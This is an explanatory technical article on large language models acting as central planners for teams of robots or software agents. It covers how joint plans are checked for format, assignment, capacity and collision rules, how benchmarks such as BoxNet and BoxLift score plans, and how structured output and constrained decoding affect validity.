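# Large language models as central planners for teams of agents: how reliably they produce valid joint plans

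## What a central planner does and when a joint plan is valid

A large language model is a computer program that has learned to produce text from a very large body of existing text. Programmers can use one to control machines by describing a situation in words, asking what should happen next, and turning the answer into commands. A model is a central planner when it alone chooses the actions of every agent in a team, whether the agents are robots or software. The main alternative is to give each agent its own model and have the models exchange messages until they agree.

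The arrangement emerged in 2023, within months of OpenAI's release of GPT-4. In *RoCo*, Mandi, Jain and Song (2023) mainly studied robot arms that discuss a task with one another, but for comparison they also had GPT-4 plan for all the arms at once. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *MindAgent*, put one model in charge of two to four cooks in a simulated kitchen. The same autumn, Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2023), in *Scalable Multi-Robot Collaboration with Large Language Models*, compared a central planner with three other arrangements on box-moving tasks with up to 32 robots.

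### The planning loop

As an example, two robots share a three-by-three floor whose cells are numbered by column and row, from (0,0) at the bottom left to (2,2) at the top right. Robot A must get from (0,1) on the left side to (2,1) on the right. Robot B must get from (1,2) at the top to (1,0) at the bottom. In one time step, a robot can move to a neighbouring cell or stay where it is.

A short program describes this state in text, listing each robot's position, goal and available moves. The model reads the text together with the rules of the task and replies with an action for each robot, such as "A: right, B: stay". A joint action is a set of actions like this, covering all agents in one time step. Another program, the checker, tests the joint action against the rules. If the checker finds a fault, it sends the model an error message and the model tries again. Otherwise, the robots carry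 out their actions, the model receives the new state as text, and the cycle repeats until the robots reach their goals or the process reaches a limit. A joint plan is a sequence of joint actions meant to reach the team's goal.

Checkers differ in how much they check. The one built by Chen, Arkin and colleagues checks only the format of the answer and whether each action is on the list of available ones. The planner must avoid collisions itself, and a collision ends the trial as a failure. *Why Solving Multi-agent Path Finding with Large Language Models has not Succeeded* (Chen, Koenig and Dilkina, 2024) used a checker that also looked for collisions, named the agents involved and asked for a correction. A step counted as failed only after five failed corrections in a row. The checker was an ordinary program rather than a second model, because a program finds collisions quickly and GPT-4 sometimes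 missed them. *Verifier-Mediated Multi-LLM Coordination for Multi-Robot Path Planning* (Khatana, Song and colleagues, 2026) turned the model's answer into full trajectories and measured the distance between every pair of robots over time. In its driving simulation, two vehicles less than 7 metres apart counted as a conflict, and the error message gave the place and time. A success rate is hard to interpret without knowing which checker was used, because a first collision ends the trial in some tests and can be corrected in others.

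The loop just described is stepwise planning, in which the model supplies one joint action at a time and receives the new state before supplying the next. In whole-plan generation, the model writes the complete joint plan in one answer. According to *ELHPlan* (2025), a complete plan cannot adapt to what happens during execution, while stepwise planning requires many calls to the model.

Early evidence on grids heavily favoured stepwise planning. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina found that, with four agents on an empty eight-by-eight map, GPT-4 Turbo succeeded 100% of the time when it planned step by step and 0% of the time when it wrote whole plans. They explain the difference by compounding errors. If a model gets each joint action right 95% of the time, independently of the others, a 20-step plan has a probability of 0.95²⁰, or about 36%, of containing no errors, whereas a stepwise planner can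 correct each error as it comes up.

That explanation depends on the repair. Miró López-Feliu and colleagues (2026), in *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics*, found the opposite on single-agent tasks, with models from 2024 and early 2025. Their best set-up solved 78% of the solvable tasks with whole plans and only 40% step by step. In the stepwise test, one illegal action ended the run, and the model received the current state only when it asked, which it did before 7% of its actions. So the advantage of stepwise planning on grids probably came from the checker and the fresh state, not from asking the model for less at a time.

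### Four questions about a plan

Many experiments report only the share of trials that succeeded. That single figure doesn't separate four questions: whether a program can parse the answer into available actions, whether the plan obeys the rules, whether it reaches the goal, and whether it is short. The example of two robots on the nine-cell floor is enough to show how these questions differ.

| Answer from the model | Can it be parsed? | Does it obey the rules? | Does it reach the goal? | Is it as short as possible? |
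|---|---|---|---|---|
| "A crosses while B keeps out of the way" | No: it names no available action | – | – | – |
| Step 1: A right, B down. Step 2: A right, B down | Yes | No: both robots enter (1,1) in step 1 | – | – |
| Step 1: A right, B stay. Step 2: A right, B stay | Yes | Yes | No: B is still at (1,2) | – |
| Steps 1 and 2: A right, B stay. Steps 3 and 4: A stay, B down | Yes | Yes | Yes | No: it takes four steps |
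| Step 1: A right, B stay. Step 2: A right, B down. Step 3: A stay, B down | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes: three steps |

A plan's makespan is the number of time steps until the last agent has finished. The minimum makespan here is three, because each robot has only one two-step route, and taking those routes would put both robots in the centre in step 1.

From here on, a valid plan is one that can be parsed and breaks none of the task's rules, even if it is long or does not reach the goal. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues follow the custom of classical planning and call a plan valid only if it also reaches the goal, so their rates of valid plans are not comparable with rates under this looser definition.

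Answering the four questions separately shows where a planner goes wrong. In the whole-plan tests of Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues, the models failed mainly by breaking the rules. Between 46% and 64% of plans, depending on the prompting method, contained an action that was impossible when it came up. Another 2.5% to 9% were legal throughout but missed the goal, and only 1.3% of answers could not be parsed. Of the plans that succeeded, 83% were as short as possible.

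Chen, Koenig and Dilkina saw a different pattern, because their checker stopped illegal moves before they took effect. Only one failure came from a step that GPT-4 Turbo could not get right. In all the others, the moves were legal but the model used far too many steps, and the team never reached its goals. In 77% of the failures, the agents moved back and forth in one part of the map. In a small example of a milder version of this problem, two agents had crossing routes and could have finished in five steps if one had waited. GPT-4 Turbo first sent both into the same cell, then pointed out the collision in the same answer and rewrote the step. The new step moved one agent away from its goal instead of having it wait, so the plan took six steps.

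Models can also differ widely in how often their plans succeed while their successful plans take about the same time. In *ParaCook*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked single models to write complete plans for one to three cooks and scored success separately from completion time. GPT-5 completed 65% of the orders and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp 45%, while humans completed all of them. Yet on the orders each model completed, their plans took about 27% and 28% of the maximum time. Some of that similarity may be due to selection, since the weaker model's successes were more often easy orders.

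### Four kinds of rule

The rules fall into four kinds. Format rules set the answer's layout and limit it to the available actions and objects; breaking one is a format error. The assignment rule gives each agent exactly one action per time step. In the kitchen game of Gong and colleagues, a team of *N* agents needs *N* commands, so an agent with nothing to do still gets a command to do nothing. Capacity rules require the agents assigned to a job to be strong enough together to do it. Collision rules keep agents out of each other's way.

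A checker can test format and assignment for one agent at a time. It can detect that "A: diagonal" is not an available move, or that A is listed under two boxes, without using B's action. It can also test each agent's move against walls and fixed obstacles separately.

Whether a command respects an agent's capacity can depend on what other agents are doing. Suppose A can lift 3 kilograms, B can lift 4, and a box weighs 6. The command "A: lift the box" is correct if B lifts too and a mistake if B is busy elsewhere. In the lifting task of Chen, Arkin and colleagues, a box rises only if the combined strength of the robots assigned to it exceeds its weight. This kind of dependence was studied well before language models were used as planners. *Partial-Order Planning with Concurrent Interacting Actions* (Boutilier and Brafman, 2011) describes two agents carrying a table loaded with blocks. If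 both lift, the blocks travel with the table, and if only one lifts, they slide off, so the effect of one agent's action can't be determined without knowing the other's. The paper's formal language therefore attaches to each action a list of what other agents must, or must not, do at the same moment. One entry forbids a second agent from picking up the same block, a clash that checking each agent's assignment separately would miss.

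Collisions, too, can be detected only from the joint action. *Multi-Agent Pathfinding* (Stern, Sturtevant and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard definitions for multi-agent path finding (MAPF), the problem of moving several agents from start cells to goal cells without conflicts. Here *a*(*t*) and *b*(*t*) are the cells of two agents at time *t*.

- A same-cell conflict occurs when *a*(*t*) = *b*(*t*).
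- A swap conflict occurs when *a*(*t*+1) = *b*(*t*) and *b*(*t*+1) = *a*(*t*): the agents exchange adjacent cells and so pass through each other.

Two agents that swap positions end up in different cells, so a checker can't detect the swap from their destinations alone. It has to compare the positions of every pair of agents before and after the move. There is one pair for two agents, six for four and 45 for ten, which a program can check easily.

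Researchers choose which conflicts to count, and the choice changes the results. Chen, Koenig and Dilkina's definition mentions only same-cell conflicts, so two agents could pass through each other without penalty. Some MAPF work goes further than the two rules above and forbids an agent from entering a cell as another agent leaves it. Under that rule, the three-step plan in the table would be illegal because B enters the centre as A moves out, and the best possible makespan would rise to four.

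The order of the checks also affects error counts. Mandi and colleagues checked parsing first, then the constraints of the task, then whether each arm could reach its target, and finally collisions. Each check applied only to plans that had passed the one before. An answer with both a format error and a collision goes back for the format error, and the collision does not show up until the format is right.

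### Why a team is harder to plan for than one agent

If each agent has *k* choices, a team of *n* agents has *k*ⁿ joint actions, because each agent's choice can be combined with any choice by the others. If robots on a grid can each move in four directions or stay put, *k* is 5, so four robots have 5⁴ = 625 joint actions and ten have 5¹⁰ = 9,765,625. With a sixth choice per robot, ten robots would have about 60 million.

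The number of possible joint plans also multiplies with each time step. *Tensor-Coord* (Rastogi, 2026) gives the example of three robots with seven actions each over 20 steps. Together they have 7⁶⁰ possible plans, more than 10⁵⁰, while one such robot alone has roughly 10¹⁷.

The effect of a growing joint action space on a language model depends on how the model is used. *Probabilistically Correct Language-based Multi-Robot Planning using Conformal Prediction* (2024) considers a planner that treats the team as one robot and picks each joint action from a multiple-choice list. With *k* actions for each of *n* robots, the list has *k*ⁿ entries, which is too many for large teams unless a model first proposes a short selection. Most central planners avoid the list and write one action per robot, so the answer grows only in proportion to the team. Chen, Arkin and colleagues ran a central planner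 for 32 robots in 2023, on a version of GPT-4 with room for about 8,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), although its success rate fell as the team grew. Rastogi therefore seems to go too far in arguing that the growth of the joint action space makes shared prompts impractically long beyond three robots.

Keeping the robots' moves consistent remains hard. On the nine-cell floor, A and B each have four open moves at the start, which makes 16 joint actions. Only two of these send both robots to the same cell, but one of those two combines the best individual move for each robot. This is typical of shared space, where the same corridor or doorway is often the best route for several robots. Khatana and colleagues start from this problem. Plans that are sensible for each robot separately can be impossible together. A central planner can take all of them into account, but its context and the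 number of decisions it must make grow with the team.

### Why use a language model at all

Exact planners, which search possible plans by a fixed procedure, have existed for decades, and some guarantee a shortest plan. They need a formal model of the task that specifies every action, its conditions and its effects. Chen, Arkin and colleagues and Mandi and colleagues both give this kind of engineering as their reason for trying language models, since existing systems for robot teams have to be rebuilt for each new scenario. A language model takes instructions in ordinary language and can move from kitchens to warehouses with a new prompt. Gong and colleagues identified three drawbacks at the outset, namely the computation required, limits on prompt length and plans that are longer than necessary.

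The objection that language models plan poorly is weaker than it was in 2023. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) tested models on 360 new tasks in the style of a planning competition. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 and the best conventional planner solved 234. GPT-3.5, a model from the period when this research began, solved none. The result does not settle how well models plan for teams from ordinary instructions, because the tasks called for a single sequence of actions, not joint actions, and the models received the formal description that language models are supposed to make unnecessary. Conventional planners also kept a clear lead on tasks that require a shortest plan, and they ran on one processor core, often finishing within seconds.

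Using a language model as the planner saves some of the engineering work, but not all of it. Chen, Arkin and colleagues still wrote by hand the functions that turn the state into text and the model's answer into robot commands. A checker for capacity and collisions also needs those rules stated exactly, and they make up a good part of the formal model that an exact planner would need.

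## Test environments and how they score a plan

Chen and colleagues built four simulated environments, BoxNet1, BoxNet2, Warehouse and BoxLift, for their 2023 comparison of planning arrangements. In each, a team of robots has to move or lift a set of boxes in as few time steps as possible, and the planner supplies one joint action at a time. The released code, *multi-agent-framework* (Chen, 2024), includes details missing from the paper and sometimes differs from it.

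### The rules of the four environments

BoxNet1 is a grid with one robot arm in each cell and coloured boxes and targets scattered over it. An arm can move a box from its own cell to a neighbouring cell, put a box on a target of the same colour in its own cell, or do nothing. The task is complete when every box has reached its target. A cell can hold any number of boxes, so there are no collisions. The only violations are orders that an arm can't carry out, such as moving a box in another cell.

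In BoxNet2, boxes sit at the corners where cells meet. An arm can move a box between two corners of its cell, move it from a corner to a target inside the cell, or do nothing. Two boxes on one corner count as a collision, which ends the trial. Up to four arms share a corner, so two orders that are each possible on their own can still cause a collision. The released code also doesn't check whether two arms have received orders for the same box. Both orders pass, and the simulator carries them out one after the other, so the box may move twice in one step.

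The robots in Warehouse drive along parallel tracks with boxes stored between them. A robot can move left, move right, pick up a box beside it, place a box in the delivery area, drive from the delivery area back onto a track, or do nothing. It can carry one box at a time. If two robots are in the same place on a track, they collide and the trial ends. Chen's code checks for these same-cell conflicts but not for swap conflicts.

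In BoxLift, which has no map, the planner decides which robots lift which box. Each robot has a lifting strength, and a box rises if the combined strength of its group exceeds its weight. The planner receives the robots' strengths and the boxes' sizes but has to estimate the weights. In the released code, a box's weight equals its size plus a random error of typically about 10%, and one box in 20 is a further 50% heavier or lighter than its size suggests. When a lift fails, the planner receives feedback that the group was too weak and can send a stronger one in the next step. Even a perfect planner would sometimes misjudge a weight, so it makes sense that a failed lift uses up a step but doesn't count as an error.

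In the other three environments, the planner receives the whole state. The prompt lists where each robot is, what it can reach and which actions it can take, including those that would cause a collision.

The table shows what happens in the released code when a planner breaks each kind of rule.

| Kind of rule | BoxNet1 | BoxNet2 | Warehouse | BoxLift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Format | Error message and retry | Error message and retry | Error message and retry | Error message and retry |
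| Assignment | Answer has one entry per robot | Answer has one entry per robot | Answer has one entry per robot | In the instructions, but no check |
| Combined capacity | No such rule | No such rule | No such rule | The step is wasted |
| Collision | No such rule | Trial ends | Trial ends | No such rule |

BoxLift is the only environment where the planner can easily assign a robot twice in one step, because its answer lists the robots under each box. The instructions forbid this, but the code doesn't check for it. If a robot is strong enough to lift any of three boxes alone, the planner can list it under all three and lift them all in the same step. Some BoxLift successes may therefore depend on plans that break this rule.

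The number of robots also overstates how much coordination the BoxNet tasks require. The grids range from two by two to four by eight cells, which gives teams of 4, 8, 16 and 32 arms. But the code creates between 5 and 15 boxes in BoxNet1 and no more than five in BoxNet2, whatever the grid size. In a BoxNet2 trial with 32 arms, most arms are therefore idle at any step. A larger grid makes the routes and the prompt longer but adds few simultaneous decisions. Warehouse and BoxLift have smaller teams of 4, 6, 8 or 10 robots, and in BoxLift the number of boxes grows with the team.

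Chen and colleagues report that the prompts in their main experiments included the earlier states and actions. In the released code for BoxNet1, however, a central planner working alone receives no such history. Its prompt has a line introducing the previous steps, with nothing after it. A central planner with local reviewers (extra models, one per robot, that comment on the planner's orders) does receive the history. If the published runs used this code, the missing history could explain part of any gap between the two arrangements in BoxNet1.

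### Five ways to fail

Chen and colleagues count a trial as a failure if any of five things happens:

1. The text exceeds the model's context limit, which was 8,192 tokens for the version of GPT-4 they used.
2. The models taking part do not agree on a joint action within a set number of rounds.
3. The planner keeps giving answers that fail the format check. The code allows six failed checks in a row.
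4. The team runs out of time steps. The limit in the code is 20 or 25 steps in BoxLift and 30 or 40 elsewhere.
5. Two boxes or two robots collide, which is possible only in BoxNet2 and Warehouse.

Disagreement between planners can't occur when a central planner works alone, so four of these failure types apply to it. Of those, only format failures and collisions mean that the planner's output was invalid, since a team can run out of steps while following every rule.

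A success rate combines all types of failure. Suppose two planners each succeed in 60% of BoxNet2 trials. In the remaining trials, the first causes a collision, while the second breaks no rules but moves boxes back and forth until time runs out. They have the same success rate, but a collision checker would help only the first.

The step limits are also loose enough that a planner can succeed with a poor plan. With four arms in BoxNet1, no box is more than three moves from its target, and the limit is 30 steps. BoxLift is even more lenient, because sending the whole team to one box at a time always works. The code ensures that all the robots together can lift the heaviest box, and it keeps only one box of each size. There are 19 possible sizes, so even the largest task, which nominally has 24 boxes, needs at most 19 of the 20 steps allowed. A planner can therefore succeed in every BoxLift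 trial without estimating any weight or dividing the team, and only the number of steps would show this.

The tests count a team as failing if it finishes on the last permitted step. In the three environments other than BoxNet2, an answer that isn't valid JSON, the structured text format the planner has to use, stops the program with an error, so the planner gets a retry only when the program can read its answer.

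Counting failures by type is more informative. Chen, Arkin and colleagues (2024) used the same four environments in *PRompt Optimization in Multi-Step Tasks (PROMST)* to test a method that rewrites prompts automatically. They recorded format errors, repeated loops, exhausted step limits and collisions separately. As the prompts improved and the planner completed more subgoals, format errors became rarer, but collisions in BoxNet2 became more common. This is probably because fewer trials ended early with a format error and more reached the later steps in which boxes might collide, not because the planning got worse. The number of collisions therefore has to be judged relative to the number of steps attempted.

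### What each measure counts

The success rate gives no credit for unfinished tasks, but a progress score gives partial credit by dividing the number of completed subgoals by the total. In BoxLift, for example, each box is a subgoal. Path-finding tests often use the share of robots that reach their goals, which is a progress score with one subgoal per robot. Another metric, the number of steps relative to a reference plan, measures a plan's efficiency and applies only to plans that complete the task.

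Suppose three robots have to cross a grid within 30 steps, and the shortest joint plan takes five. The measures would score four possible outcomes as follows.

| Outcome | Valid throughout? | Success rate | Share that arrive | Steps relative to the shortest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three arrive in 5 steps | Yes | 100% | 100% | 1.0 |
| All three arrive in 10 steps | Yes | 100% | 100% | 2.0 |
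| Two arrive and the third moves back and forth until the limit | Yes | 0% | 67% | – |
| Two arrive and the third then drives into one of them | No | 0% | 67% | – |

When two of three robots arrive, the arrival score is 67% and the success rate is zero. Neither figure shows whether the third robot got lost or crashed.

*MASTraceBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the arrival share for one of its tasks, in which a model writes a complete joint plan for robots on a grid. The researchers chose this score because a pass-or-fail score would miss small improvements between drafts of a plan, such as two robots arriving instead of one. On 157 maps, plans from a single call to Qwen3-32B, an open model from 2025, brought an average of about 70% of the robots to their goals.

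The average share of robots that arrive doesn't determine the success rate. If every map had three robots and the average were 67%, the success rate could be zero, with two robots arriving on every map, or 67%, with all three arriving on two-thirds of the maps and none on the rest.

A planner's progress score can be much higher than its success rate. In the PROMST experiments, Chen and colleagues rewrote the BoxLift prompt for GPT-3.5 over several rounds. The progress score rose from 0.34 to 0.90, but the share of tasks completed rose only from 18% to 31%. The first rewrite doubled the score to 0.69 but raised completion by just three percentage points. This is roughly what one would expect when a task has many parts. If each of ten boxes had an independent 90% chance of being lifted, all ten would be lifted in 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%, of trials.

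Chen and colleagues preferred the progress score because the success rate barely changes when almost every trial fails, which makes it a poor guide in a search for better prompts. This is a good reason to use the progress score when developing a planner. For a warehouse operator, however, a plan that leaves one robot blocking an aisle may be of little use, so the success rate is closer to what matters.

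The researchers also tried scores that account for collisions and extra steps, either by subtracting a penalty for each one or by dividing by a factor that grows with their number. Prompts tuned to these scores did better on them but slightly worse on progress alone. Combined scores are useful for tuning, but they depend on how large a penalty the researchers choose, so they are a poor basis for comparing results from different papers.

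With the original handwritten prompts, GPT-4's progress scores were 1.0 in BoxLift, 0.65 in BoxNet1, 0.34 in BoxNet2 and 0.16 in Warehouse. Claude 3 Opus scored 0.42 in BoxNet2 and 0.21 in Warehouse. By this measure, BoxLift was already too easy for GPT-4, while Warehouse left plenty of room for improvement. These models date from 2023 and early 2024, so their scores are a poor guide to what a 2026 model would achieve.

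Chen and colleagues score each method's step count relative to the other methods they compare. Their code divides the steps in each run by the fewest steps any method needed on the same task, then averages the results. A method therefore scores 1.0 only if it matches the fewest steps on every task it solves. The paper describes a different calculation, in which each method's average is divided by the lowest average among the methods. That would give the best method a score of exactly 1.0, but the lowest score reported for BoxNet1 is 1.33, which the code's calculation could explain. Neither calculation compares a plan with the shortest possible one, so the best method can look efficient even if every method wastes half its steps.

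### Small samples and missing failures

Chen and colleagues ran ten trials for each team size, or 40 per environment. Those numbers leave a lot of uncertainty. If a planner succeeds in a share *p* of *n* trials, Wilson's formula gives a 95% interval for its underlying success rate:

(*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*), with *z* = 1.96

The central planner's 36 successes in 40 BoxLift trials give *p* = 0.9 and *n* = 40. The formula then gives (0.948 ± 0.105)/1.096, an interval from about 77% to 96%. The interval for a single team size is much wider. Nine successes in ten trials give a range from 60% to 98%, and even ten out of ten gives a lower bound of only about 72%. Researchers would need roughly 140 trials to estimate a success rate near 90% to within five percentage points either way.

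The planner with local reviewers and the planner alone attempted the same tasks, which makes them a little easier to compare. In BoxLift, the planner with reviewers succeeded in all 40 trials and the planner alone in 36. If the two were equally good, each of the four tasks where their results differed would be as likely to favour one as the other, and the chance of all four favouring the same one would be 2 × (1/2)⁴, or 12.5%. The BoxLift result is therefore weak evidence of a real difference. The much larger gaps in BoxNet2 and Warehouse are harder to attribute to chance.

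The interval covers only chance variation in which tasks came up, not changes in the prompt or the model, which can matter more, as with the BoxLift prompts for GPT-3.5. Pooling the four team sizes can also hide a decline as teams grow. A total of 36 out of 40 might mean nine successes at every size, or ten at each of the three smaller sizes and six at the largest. More evidence would have to come from new tasks, because the code sets the model's temperature to zero, so rerunning the same tasks would produce nearly the same answers.

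Chen and colleagues averaged steps and tokens over successful runs only, so a method that solves only the easy tasks has its efficiency judged on easy tasks. In Warehouse, the planner with reviewers completed 25 of 40 trials with GPT-4 and 4 of 40 with GPT-3.5, yet its relative step counts were almost the same, at 1.16 and 1.19. Dividing each run's step count by that of the best run on the same task corrects for longer tasks, but not for tasks on which the weaker model would have wasted more steps had it finished.

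Leaving out failures also understates how many tokens unreliable methods use per completed task. In successful Warehouse runs, the planner with reviewers used about nine times as many tokens as the planner alone, but it succeeded in 62.5% of trials, compared with 15% for the planner alone. If failed runs used as many tokens as successful ones, the planner with reviewers used only about twice as many tokens per completed task. The real ratio could be higher or lower, since a failed run uses few tokens if it ends in an early collision and many if it loops until the step limit. Dividing the total tokens from all runs by the number of completed tasks would give the real ratio.

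### What a good test reports

A useful report would count violations by type and give the number of joint actions attempted, so that readers can calculate rates. It would also separate the share of joint actions that are valid on the first attempt from the share that are valid after retries, because a checker that catches errors can make a weak planner look reliable. Suppose each attempt at a joint action has an independent 80% chance of being valid. With up to three retries, 1 − 0.2⁴, or 99.8%, of joint actions end up valid. The planner would then get through a 20-step task without an invalid step 97% of the time, compared with 1% without retries. Real planners often repeat their mistakes, so the gain would usually be smaller, and readers would need both rates to see how large it was.

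The same tasks should also go to an exact solver that guarantees a shortest plan. Its result shows whether a task can be solved within the step limit and gives a reference plan length that does not depend on which other methods were compared. In BoxLift, the solver would need the true weights, which the planner is not given, so its plan would be a lower bound on the number of steps rather than a fair target. A simple rule, such as sending every robot to one box at a time, is a useful second reference there, because a planner that takes as many steps as that rule has saved no steps by dividing the team.

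## Instructions, output formats and parsing

Most of a central planner's prompt is fixed text that a programmer writes once. Before each step, a program adds a description of the current state. The wording of the fixed text and the answer format it requires affect how often the planner's output is valid.

### What goes into the prompt

For a planner working alone, the prompts that Chen and colleagues wrote for their 2023 comparison have five parts:

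1. The task description gives the planner its role, the goal and the rules, such as the BoxNet2 rule that a corner can hold only one box.
2. The history lists earlier states and joint actions.
3. The current state gives the position of every box and target.
4. The menu lists the actions available to each robot.
5. The format instruction shows how to write the answer, with a sample.

If the checker rejects an answer, the next prompt also contains an error message.

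Chen and colleagues tested the planner with local reviewers with no history, with a record of states and actions, and with that record plus the full dialogue between the models. It did much worse with no history than with the record of states and actions. Adding the dialogue made the prompt longer without enough benefit to justify it. The researchers dropped the oldest steps once the prompt reached 3,500 tokens. History matters most in BoxLift, because without a record of failed lifts a planner may assign the same group to a box it has already failed to lift.

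A program builds the menu of actions by computing what each robot could do if the others stayed still, so robots can still collide even if the model chooses only from the menu.

### Formats that enforce a rule

The planner answers in JSON, which stores information as pairs of a key and a value. In BoxNet, each key is an arm and each value is its order:

```
{"Agent[2.5, 0.5]": "move(box_green, square[2.5, 1.5])",
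 "Agent[0.5, 1.5]": "move(box_red, target_red)"}
```

The numbers give the centre of each arm's cell. An arm with nothing to do is left out. In BoxLift, each key is a box and each value lists the robots that should lift it:

```
{"box[1.7V]": "agent[2.5W]",
 "box[6.0V]": "agent[1.5W], agent[5.5W]"}
```

Here V marks a box's size and W a robot's strength. As long as no key appears twice, the BoxNet format enforces the assignment rule by giving each arm at most one order. The BoxLift format does not enforce this rule, so the planner could add agent[2.5W] to the second group as well.

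Both sample answers in the handwritten BoxLift prompt that Chen and colleagues published with PROMST make this mistake. Each lists one robot under two boxes, although the prompt includes the rule that a robot can be used only once per step. Using robots as keys in BoxLift too, with a box as each value, would remove the problem. The checker would then have to group the robots by box and add up their strengths, which is easy for a program.

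Even the BoxNet format depends on how the parser, the program that reads the JSON, handles repeated keys. The JSON standard, RFC 8259, recommends unique keys but doesn't require them. Some parsers report an error when a key repeats, but many, including the standard ones in Python and JavaScript, keep only the last value and give no warning. If the planner gives one arm two orders, these parsers drop the first, and a checker that receives only the parsed answer can't detect the repeat. The rest of the plan may depend on the dropped order. A Python program can catch repeated keys by checking the full list of key-value pairs before the parser builds the object.

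Repeated keys may have been a problem in these tests. The best BoxNet1 prompt that PROMST found for GPT-4 includes a rule headed "Unique Agent Keys" and instructions for what to do if the planner has given an arm several tasks.

### Faults that a parser or a menu can catch

An answer can fail at three points before anyone asks whether it is a good plan. The examples below are from BoxNet2.

| Fault | Example | How a program finds it |
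|---|---|---|
| The answer can't be parsed | A closing bracket is missing | The parser fails |
| An action is not on the menu | An arm is told to move a box to a corner of another cell | It compares the order with that arm's menu |
| The orders break a joint rule | Two arms move boxes to the same empty corner | It compares the orders with each other |

A missing bracket and an action outside the list of available actions are both format errors. For an unlisted action, the 2023 checker returns a message with the arm's name and the statement that its task "is not in the available actions, please re-plan again".

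### Constrained decoding

A language model writes one token at a time. At each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a program called the decoder picks one. In constrained decoding, the decoder first rules out every token that would break a given grammar, a set of rules for which texts are allowed. It then scales up the probabilities of the remaining tokens so that they add up to one:

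*P*′(token) = *P*(token) / *Z* for an allowed token, and 0 for any other,

where *Z* is the total probability of the allowed tokens. Suppose robot A can move right or stay, and the model gives "right" a probability of 50%, "diagonal" 30% and "stay" 20%. Then *Z* is 0.7, and the decoder picks "right" with a probability of about 71% and "stay" with about 29%. It can't pick "diagonal".

Developers usually supply the grammar as a schema, a description of the keys and values that a JSON answer may contain. OpenAI's *Structured outputs*, a guide for developers, promises that answers will include every required key and use only permitted values. The two exceptions it lists are refusals on safety grounds and answers cut off by the length limit. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* gives a similar guarantee for its Claude models and attributes it to constrained decoding.

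A schema for BoxNet can require one entry for each arm and restrict each entry to that arm's menu plus "do nothing". This prevents both kinds of format error. If the grammar also fixes the order of the arms, the output cannot repeat a key.

Constrained decoding doesn't rule out collisions and can make them more likely. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, show that it divides the original probability of any complete answer that fits the grammar by the product of the *Z* values from every step. Because no *Z* is above 1, they conclude that constrained decoding never makes a correct answer less likely, provided that the answer fits the grammar and that the prompt and the model's reasoning stay the same. But the same calculation applies to a correctly formatted plan that contains a collision. Constrained decoding moves probability from broken JSON both to valid plans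 and to plans that break a joint rule.

In principle, a grammar could list only the joint actions that break no rule. For the two robots on the nine-cell floor, it would list 14 of the 16 possible joint actions at the start. For ten robots with five moves each, a program would have to check nearly ten million joint actions at every step. A custom decoder could instead remove a cell from the remaining robots' options as soon as one robot is assigned to it. An ordinary JSON schema can't express this rule, and applying it could leave the last robot in the list with no legal move.

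A schema also can't check capacity, because it can't add up the strengths of the robots in a list. Commercial services restrict schemas further. According to Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models*, schemas for Claude don't support numerical limits or limits on text length. Databricks' *Structured outputs* allows at most 64 keys in a schema, enough for a team of 32, and its service doesn't enforce limits on the size of lists.

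Stepwise planning adds preparation time, because the menus change after every joint action and the schema has to change with them. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (Chavan, 2026) tested two tools that prepare schemas. XGrammar took 4 to 8 milliseconds to prepare a new schema, while Outlines took 2 to 5 seconds on average, depending on the model. With Outlines, preparing the schemas for a 30-step task would take between one and two and a half minutes.

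### How reliable structured output is in 2026

Recent models usually produce the right format even when nothing forces them to. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and asked for an answer in JSON. GPT-5.4's answers matched the schema 99.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview's 93.9%. If errors were independent and the planner had no retries, GPT-5.4 would complete 20 steps without a format error about 87% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about 28%. A retry or constrained decoding would prevent most of these failures.

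Models get the format right much more often than the content. When extracting facts from documents, GPT-5.4 filled in 79.8% of the values correctly, but only 46.9% of its answers were right in every detail. These percentages don't carry over to joint plans, but a planner's answers can also match the schema and still be wrong.

Chavan found the same gap in five models with between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. Without constraints, four of them matched the schema on 11 or 13 of 14 tasks, and the fifth matched it on all 14. With constrained decoding, all five matched it on every task. In many cases this also corrected the content, for example when a model had written a price as text instead of a number. But one task needed two commands, a web search and an email, and the smallest model issued only the search, with or without constraints. The schema required at least one command, so the answer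 passed. Another model produced both commands under constraint, but the body of its email was just "1. 2. 3. 4. 5." A planner forced to include every robot could fail in a similar way, by writing "do nothing" for robots it would otherwise have left out.

### Whether the format harms reasoning

Older research suggested that asking for JSON makes models reason less well. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *The Format Tax*, tested ten models to find out whether the request itself or constrained decoding caused the decline. In the six open-weight models, the request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and constrained decoding lowered it by another 1.6. Three of the four commercial models lost almost no accuracy or improved when given the request without constrained decoding.

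Of the tasks tested, logic puzzles that require several facts to fit together are the most like a joint plan. Asking for JSON lowered Qwen3-32B's score on these puzzles by 6.6 points, but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's by 1.5 points and GPT-5.4 nano's by 13.5.

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, found much larger losses on 100 hard mathematics problems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored about 89% with or without JSON, but Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7% to 52.5% with JSON. Haiku lost nothing in Lee and colleagues' experiments, including on competition mathematics. The difference probably lies in the test conditions. Fan's format required separate fields for the known values, the approach, each step and its verification, and many of Haiku's answers ran out of space. Lack of space can't be the whole explanation, because GPT-4o mini lost 28 points even when Fan gave it four times as much.

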